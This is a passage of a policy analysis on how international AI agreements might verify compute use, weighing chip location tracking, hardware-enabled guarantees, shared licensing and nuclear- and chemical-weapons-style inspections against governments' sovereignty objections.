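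Trade friction could still spread to these talks because of how the governments have organised them. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) says the September discussion took place within the trade consultation mechanism, where the same senior officials handle tariffs. If China suspended the trade consultations over a new chip rule, it might suspend the AI dialogue too, even if it had no complaint about the dialogue itself. The opinion column in The Korea Times argues for keeping AI safety separate from the economic contest.

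None of this tests the weaker reading, because the governments have agreed to talk, to report incidents and to keep humans in charge of military decisions, but not to let anyone check their computers. China could be sincere about all three commitments and still refuse to let an American-designed chip report on a Chinese training run.

### Trust in technology that does not exist yet

The mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty, such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proofs of training, are the least mature in Ansari's survey. Even if two governments had completely trusted each other's chips, they could not have reliably used them to verify a limit on training.

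This is a simpler explanation for the lack of verified agreements than sovereignty, and domestic regulation provides some evidence for it. The European Union sets legal duties by the amount of computing used in training, the United States briefly did something similar under an executive order, and Britain relies on voluntary testing. According to Ansari, none of them has established an independent technical means of checking the figures that developers report. A government regulating its own companies does not face objections based on another state's sovereignty, so there must be some other obstacle. The comparison is imperfect because a domestic regulator can demand documents and take a company to court, and so has less need for technical checks.

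But governments could already cap the size of data centres and check compliance by measuring power use and sending inspectors, and they have not agreed to do so. Ansari describes international proposals for governing compute as still conceptual or in early negotiation, so something besides immature technology is probably holding governments back.

The most obvious possible obstacle to agreement is that the two leading powers, the United States and China, do not want limits. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal discussions on AI governance with China, because they saw a winner-takes-all race. The autumn talks made part of that judgement out of date, but in November Trump still told leaders at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Sullivan thought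 Chinese officials regarded the most extreme risks as rather abstract. Lack of will may also help explain why verification technology is immature, since governments have little reason to pay for equipment to verify a treaty they do not intend to sign.

Supporters of early deployment can argue that tracking would help prepare for a treaty, because companies improve a technology by using it. This is likely true of location checks and of attestation, which Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already performs on newer chips. Research on tamper protection under the Chip Security Act would also be useful to a treaty. Tracking is less likely to improve methods for counting and proving the work chips do, because an export rule mainly requires officials to know where chips are.

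Commercial pressure may also favour a meter that is unsuited to a treaty. The cheapest option is to adapt the counters already in chips, which Ansari recommends for domestic rules where operators cooperate. For higher assurance, Ansari favours a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, which would monitor all data entering and leaving the AI chip. Nobody has established how much this would slow the chip. Companies that only need to satisfy BIS have little reason to build it, so early deployment could improve location checks for years without producing the meter a treaty needs.

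The evidence to December 2026 suggests that verified agreements are absent more because the technology is missing and governments lack the will than because of objections to tracking. Tracking may still make checks inside chips harder to negotiate once the checks work and governments want them.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different, though the evidence so far is thin.

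| Main obstacle | What one would expect to see | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of American chips | Governments accept inspectors and power meters but refuse checks that run on American chips | None; proposals have not reached that point |
| Restrictions on buying chips | China makes progress on AI safety depend on export controls, whether or not the chips carry tracking | China reportedly did so in 2024; Greer says export controls did not come up in September 2026 |
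| Immature technology | Regulators cannot verify training even at home, and interest grows once prototypes work | Regulators at home still rely on what developers report |
| Lack of will | Governments refuse limits that they could check with simple methods | The United States and China have agreed to talk but not to limit training |

The clearest test of these objections would be to offer China a working meter that American and Chinese engineers had examined and that neither government controlled alone. If China rejected the meter but accepted inspectors, distrust of hardware would look like a real obstacle. If it rejected both, it would probably be objecting to the limits themselves. Washington would face the same test with Chinese chips. If it refused to trust a meter on a Huawei processor, that would show that American tracking was not the only source of distrust.

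If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, China's response will provide a more immediate test. If Chinese negotiators then refused to discuss checks on chips but kept talking about incidents and testing, that would support the weaker reading of the claim. But Congress was planning to pass the Match Act in the same defence bill, and Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that restrictions on chipmaking equipment were likely to be "a pretty big red line" for China. If Beijing broke off the AI dialogue after the bill passed, it would be very hard to tell whether chip tracking had contributed to the decision.

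## Technical designs and treaty terms meant to meet the objections

A government that would refuse a chip with an American kill switch might accept one that only confirms its approximate location, or one controlled under rules that several governments have agreed on. Researchers have proposed many such alternatives. Most answer one objection well but do little to address the others, so their value depends on whether a government mainly fears surveillance, coercion or the loss of legal authority on its own territory.

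### Telling outsiders less

The simplest change is to make the result of a location check less precise. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) notes that a chip could delay its reply until the timing only just proves that it is in the permitted region. A chip in Johor that could answer a landmark server in Singapore in 3 ms might instead answer after 12 ms. The maximum distance the timing allows between the chip and the server would then grow from 300 km to 1,200 km, a radius that includes Jakarta but still excludes mainland China.

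In another version, the chip itself sends the timing signal anonymously, then signs a statement that it is in a permitted location. The landmark server learns almost nothing. But the regulator has to trust the clock and software inside the chip, whereas an ordinary location check relies mainly on the chip's private key.

Reporting only a chip's approximate location addresses most of the complaint about surveillance. It does not replace the host state's consent, so a government that objects to any foreign check on its territory would still object. A treaty would also have to set a minimum distance between landmark servers and data centres, because a server next door could locate a chip very precisely.

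Operators could instead keep the signed records and release them on request. Nuclear inspectors already use both methods. The IAEA says its monitoring equipment either transmits data securely in real time or stores it for inspectors to review on site. For chips, local storage would suit laboratories that keep their machines offline. It would also let the host government read each request before any data left the country, as China's Data Security Law requires when a foreign law enforcement body asks for stored data.

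If the chip dates, numbers and signs every record, the operator cannot alter or remove one without detection, but can still refuse to hand the records over. In an agreement between states, a refusal would at least warn the other parties, whereas a smuggler evading an export ban would ignore the request. Operator-held records are therefore much better suited to a treaty than to an export ban.

### Leaving out the shutdown function

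Designing chips so that a foreign government cannot shut them down directly addresses the fear of dependence and most of the owner's objection. Petrie and colleagues say that hardware built only to verify claims would give states no new coercive power. That holds only if nobody later adds a shutdown function through a firmware update. A treaty could forbid such updates, but the protection would be stronger if the chip also rejected any firmware that the host government had not signed.

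Some designs include a self-destruct mechanism against tampering. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) suggested using nanothermite, a powder that burns extremely hot, with a fail-safe that would ignite it if the protective circuit lost power. The 2025 design is less destructive. It wipes the chip's secret keys if someone opens the enclosure, and can also blow microscopic fuses. It keeps the tamper-response circuit separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which means a foreign government could not use it as a kill switch. The owner would still bear the cost of false alarms.

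An agreement that requires a way to shut down data centres could leave that power with the host state. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe a system in which all AI chips are kept in monitored buildings. If checks are inconclusive, the operator powers down the machines and inspectors confirm that they stay off. If local officials ordered a shutdown in Malaysia, for example, nobody would be enforcing foreign law there. But the arrangement would fail as soon as the host stopped cooperating.

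Most treaty proposals do not use on-site inspectors alone. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include inspectors, but six also include a kill switch or offline licensing.

### Firmware that outsiders can inspect

Publishing the firmware's source code is the best answer to an allegation like Beijing's that the H20 had a back door, which Nvidia could only deny. With the code, Chinese engineers could check what each function did, build the firmware themselves and compare it with the version on the chip.

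They would still have to establish that the silicon matched its published design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest testing a random sample of about one finished device in 1,000, including detailed imaging of at least some of the chips. If a manufacturer had secretly altered *n* chips, and testers always recognised an altered chip, the chance of catching at least one would be

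$$1 - 0.999^{n}$$

The chance that sampling detects tampering is under 10 per cent with 100 altered chips, 63 per cent with 1,000 and 95 per cent with 3,000. Sampling is therefore good at exposing tampering on the scale needed to hide a large training run, but it is likely to miss a handful of altered chips, and stealing a powerful model from a protected system may take only one.

Openness has also failed to settle suspicions before. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, even though anyone could read the specifications. They propose that engineers from rival states design the parts together and justify each choice to one another. Even then, inspection would leave the chip's owner dependent on whoever issues its licence, since code that anyone can read might still stop the chip when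 the licence runs out.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date can protect a chip's owner by ending the control and leaving the chip unrestricted. It can also threaten the owner if the permission to use the chip is what expires, because the chip then stops working.

Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments" that work in the owner's favour. An owner locks a set of chips to agreed rules for a fixed period, say a year, and cannot revoke the commitment early. Afterwards the owner is free unless it commits again. A government that fears a treaty will outlast its purpose gets a firm end date. If all parties promise to renew well before the deadline, a state planning to leave would have to miss its renewal first, which gives the others some warning.

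If a chip's permission to operate has to expire, the chip could fall back on a "baseline ruleset" instead of stopping. It might still run any program in a small cluster, or an approved AI model in a cluster of any size. A Malaysian hospital could then keep using an approved diagnostic model after the licence for its chips lapsed, but a laboratory could not train a large new model. This would remove much of the fear that essential services could be shut down. The fallback is technically difficult, however, because nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole in it might stay open for the life of the chip.

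### Appeals and equal treatment

An independent appeal body could hold its own key for signing short licence extensions, which would keep an owner's chips running until the body ruled. This would help a company facing an error or a biased official. It would give the host government a say only if that government helped appoint the body.

The Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the United States, which leaves it open to the complaint that it discriminates. Applying the same controls to the supplier country's own chips would answer that complaint and give American companies a strong reason to keep the controls mild. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good precedent. Any member may request a "challenge" inspection of any facility on another member's territory, declared or not, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty treats its members less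 equally, because it obliges only those without nuclear weapons to accept international safeguards.

Applying the same rule to every country can still leave one government with more power than the others. If every AI chip needed a licence from Washington, data centres in Texas and Johor would follow the same rule, but only the US government could refuse to renew a licence. To address this, other governments would need a share of control over the licences.

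### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are the most developed proposal for sharing control. The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple conceived the idea, and the British research funder ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it.

A second processor, the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, inside the same tamper-proof enclosure. It could read the data and instructions going in and out, sign statements about them, and encrypt anything that leaves. It could also block work that broke rules agreed by its owners or by several governments. Its design would be public. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider building the processor into new chips, retrofitting it to existing ones, or adapting the network controller that already handles a server's traffic.

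The privacy of the scheme comes from combining many detailed records into one general claim. Suppose the company in Johor wants to prove that its 1,000 H100s did not train a large model in the past 30 days. At roughly 10^15 operations a second each, the chips could have done

$$1{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 2{,}592{,}000 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

The guarantee processors sign receipts for climate simulations that used 2.0 × 10^24 operations. The chips could have performed another 0.6 × 10^24 that month, enough to train the BLOOM language model, so these receipts alone do not rule out a large training run. The company also needs signed evidence that the chips were idle for the rest of the month, which the guarantee processors could provide. A foreign inspector would then learn that no large training run took place, but would not see the simulation results.

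The sovereignty benefits have shrunk as the design has become more realistic. The 2024 memo said that checks on the chip itself would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking "or even human inspections". By April 2025, Aarne and Petrie thought that a registry and random inspections would probably be necessary at first, because nobody could fully trust the enclosure. The memo also gave the end of 2025 as a hoped-for date for convincing prototypes. In April 2026, Ansari still judged hardware controls in general to be feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

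### Verification or automatic rules

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of international agreement that could use this hardware. In a verification-based agreement, chips only produce evidence. A state that breaks the rules, or stops supplying evidence, faces retaliation from the others, who would probably abandon the limits as well. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and no state can change the rules alone.

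Verification is much easier to reconcile with the objections. The operator knows what it is disclosing and can refuse an unlawful demand, and nobody can switch anything off. Automatic rules bind a government even after it changes its mind, which is exactly what a state worried about its freedom of decision would dislike. A weaker state might still want them, because they also bind the United States and China. (A country that makes its own chips could leave gradually by producing unrestricted ones, so the importers would be bound most tightly.)

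Aarne and Petrie think the milder agreement, based on verification, is likely to be more stable than one that relies on automatic rules in the chips. If a state cheats on a verification-based agreement and the others notice, they can respond at once with unrestricted chips. If it secretly defeats the automatic rules on its own chips, its rivals' chips stay restricted while it pulls ahead. The argument depends on quick detection. A drawback is that an agreement that leaves everyone with unrestricted chips could collapse into a race overnight.

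A simple model supports their view that agreements could last. Cooperation is worth 1 to each of two rival powers. Winning an AI race is worth *U*, the race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, and the first to break the agreement wins with probability *w* if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth nothing. A state keeps its word if

$$U \times (1-p) \times w < 1$$

With *U* at 1.5 and *p* at 10 per cent, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. But the model leaves out the drawbacks of intrusion. If foreign control over its chips made the agreement worth only 0.8 to a government, the threshold would fall to 59 per cent. Sovereignty objections could therefore weaken an agreement even after everyone had signed it. The inputs are guesses, and the model treats defeat by a rival as being as bad as a global catastrophe, which the paper acknowledges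 may understate the temptation to cheat.

### Sovereignty and the balance of power

Aarne and Petrie also discuss "sovereignty guarantees", in which a state proves that its AI work will not threaten other states, above all by undermining their nuclear deterrents. The term does not refer to control over one's own data centres. A balance-of-power guarantee is more ambitious and stops any major state from getting too far ahead, for instance by capping the computing used in training or by making those in the lead share their models.

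A leading state would much prefer to give the sovereignty guarantee because it lets that state keep its lead. A state that is behind has reason to insist on the balance of power early, while it still has military and economic leverage. The sovereignty guarantee may also be more intrusive, since verifying that nobody is inventing an unforeseen weapon against nuclear deterrents could eventually mean monitoring a country's entire research system, whereas verifying a cap on computing means counting operations.

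One version of the balance-of-power guarantee would let each bloc disable much of the other's AI hardware. The threat of a shutdown would deter both sides, somewhat as nuclear weapons do. This addresses the fear of coercion by making the threat mutual, but it does nothing for countries outside the blocs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could vote together as a single party, in which case a country such as Malaysia would have only a fraction of a vote.

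### Five states and one switch

Suppose five states, A to E, share control of the chips in all their data centres, and some suspect A of breaking the agreement. A's protection against a shutdown depends on how many states have to approve it.

| States needed for a shutdown | Who can stop A's chips | Who can block a shutdown | Licence rule with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three | One state and two allies, against A and the fifth state | Any three | The chips run if three states sign |
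| Any four | B, C, D and E, if they all agree | Any two, such as A and one ally | The chips run if two states sign |
| All five | Nobody, unless A agrees | Any one, including A | The chips run if one state signs |

In general, if *k* of *n* states must approve a decision, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 of them to block it. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If a decision needs four votes out of five, a single objector still leaves four.)

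Requiring more votes to punish state A protects it better from abuse but weakens enforcement. A simple majority of three out of five protects A only if the other states decide independently. If B makes the chips, and C and D depend on B for their supply, B can probably get three votes whenever it wants them. If four votes are required, A needs only one ally to block a punishment. This protects A even when it is guilty, because that ally could keep a forbidden training run going even if the other three states voted to stop it. If all five votes are required, A can veto its own punishment.

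The last column matters because an expiring licence is a more dependable way to stop chips than a shutdown command. Requiring more states to approve a shutdown protects A, but requiring more states to sign A's licence makes its chips easier to stop. If all five had to sign, any one of them could stop A's chips by not signing. A treaty that required "unanimous control" could therefore give A either complete protection or none, so its drafters would have to say which decision needed unanimity.

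Aarne and Petrie's preferred arrangement mixes the two. All the main parties must sign any change to the rules, each version of the firmware expires after about three months, and a majority can extend the existing version if negotiations fail. In a group of five states, the others could not impose a new rule on state A, but any three could refuse the extension and let everyone's chips lock, including their own. They would be unlikely to do so unless they had secretly found a way around the lock.

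Shared control answers Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure. If A's chips need signatures from two of five issuers, then to stop the chips an attacker has to keep four issuers offline until the licences run out, and to forge a licence they have to steal two keys. However, O'Gara and colleagues list licensing by several parties among the problems researchers still have to solve.

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* bars both the accuser and the accused from voting on a challenge inspection, so neither can veto it. Under Article IX, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. States have accepted this rule for inspections, but letting other governments turn off a country's computers would require them to accept much more.

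### Seals, cameras and managed access

Nuclear safeguards show that an agreement can support extensive monitoring without the power to shut anything down. The IAEA's monitoring network includes over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. A seal shows that someone has opened a door but doesn't stop them from opening it. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* explains that inspectors use each metal seal once, then send it back for analysis to make sure it is the original and hasn't been tampered with. They can check a fibre-optic seal on the spot by comparing its unique pattern with a photograph from an earlier visit.

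Similar seals on a rack of chips would completely address the fear of coercion, since breaking one has no effect on the machines. But most of the evidence would stay in the building until an inspector came, so the host would have to admit inspectors regularly. Some governments may object to that more than to a signal from a chip.

Chemical weapons inspections are a closer model for protecting secrets. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, reproduced in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets the inspected country use "managed access". The country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals relevant to the treaty. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another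 way. The treaty also has an annex on confidential information, which is as binding as the articles, according to the same site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

In a data centre, managed access might let inspectors count the chips, read the power meter and pick racks at random, while the company covered its screens and kept its models and customer lists out of sight. They would probably learn less about the company's business than Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software reports continuously.

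Governments have also fitted these inspections into their own law. Under a guide from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, Indian officials escort the international inspectors and protect the plant's confidential information. Australia's statute (Australian Government, 2014) provides for managed access and agreements about individual facilities. It also makes interfering with monitoring equipment an offence, so an Australian company that breaks a camera would be tried in an Australian court. Malaysia could address the sovereignty objection similarly by passing its own law on chip checks and having its own officials accompany the inspectors.

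Inspectors routinely visit chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Managed access has not yet been tested against a government determined to hide something from a challenge team.

### Equipment that both sides must trust

Some secrets are too sensitive for an inspector to see even briefly. An information barrier is an instrument that measures the secret item and displays only a conclusion. Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on such instruments for disarmament checks. The detectors would examine a nuclear weapon component and show a green light if it had the expected properties. No treaty has yet used the equipment.

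The host has to trust that such a device does not secretly record information, while the inspector needs to know that its results are accurate. Measures that reassure one tend to worry the other. The host may rig a detector it supplies to show a green light every time, but a detector from the inspector may contain a hidden recorder. Once the detector has measured a real weapon, the host will not let the inspector take the detector home, so the inspector cannot examine the device that produced the result.

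A partial solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose which to use and which to take apart. If the host has rigged one of ten devices and the inspector takes apart five, the host has an even chance of being caught beforehand.

Monitoring equipment also has to work unattended. ESARDA's *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), from the European association for safeguards research, requires devices to run without failure while an inspector is away, for example for three months, and to make any falsified data recognisable. According to an IAEA presentation, sharing equipment with plant operators can make inspections less burdensome, but safeguards become easier to defeat when the operator or the state knows exactly how well the equipment performs.

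Open firmware reveals the design to potential attackers, which is a real argument against it. Aarne and Petrie reply that the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know the design anyway, so secrecy would mostly keep out independent experts who might find flaws. This seems right for an agreement between governments, but it is less convincing for smugglers, who would gain access to the design.

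If rival blocs cannot agree on one design, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the chip whenever their answers differ. A false report would then get through only if both processors gave the same false answer. They assume for illustration that this design might raise the extra cost of the security hardware from 5 to 10 per cent.

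Requiring each bloc's processor to give matching answers protects well against a processor that gives false answers to hide a violation, but poorly against one built to disable the chip. A hidden trigger in one bloc's processor could make it give a wrong answer, and the mismatch would lock the chip, so each bloc would have a kill switch. It would be safer to send an inspector after a mismatch and leave the chip running in the meantime.

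### Where chips differ from reactors and chemical plants

The most obvious difference from nuclear inspection is the number of things to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The IAEA has a core group of about 275 inspectors for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and they verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. If chips were kept in sealed racks of 72, there would be some 280,000 racks, about ten times the number of seals verified that year. An agency could check a random sample, but the agency would still have to be far larger than the IAEA or rely heavily on remote reports, which many governments object to.

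Chips are also easier to lose track of. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them, but have identified the buildings that house only about 15 per cent. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. This makes the designs that most respect sovereignty less effective, because a chip that only responds to queries is no use if nobody knows to query its owner. A chip with an expiring licence stops working when the licence runs out, even if nobody knows where it is.

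Chemical inspectors already visit private companies, so private ownership is a smaller difference than it seems. But a data centre changes much faster than most chemical plants. Operators replace failed chips every week, and a sealed enclosure makes this harder. Many also rent their machines to customers who have signed no treaty and have their own secrets, so a managed-access plan would have to cover the customers as well as the owner.

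The hardest difference to address is who makes the equipment. An IAEA camera is separate from the reactor it monitors, so a state that distrusts the camera can still trust its reactor. A guarantee processor would share an enclosure with the chip it reports on, and a company from one of the parties would probably have designed both. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to develop from commercial security features and American export rules. They concede that other countries could not entirely trust these versions, because no international body would have monitored their production.

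The small number of manufacturers could, in principle, make the problem manageable. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need, and TSMC makes almost all the most advanced logic, so inspectors from several countries could watch production at relatively few sites. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most secretive factories, and might well raise the same objections that Malaysia could raise about a data centre in Johor.
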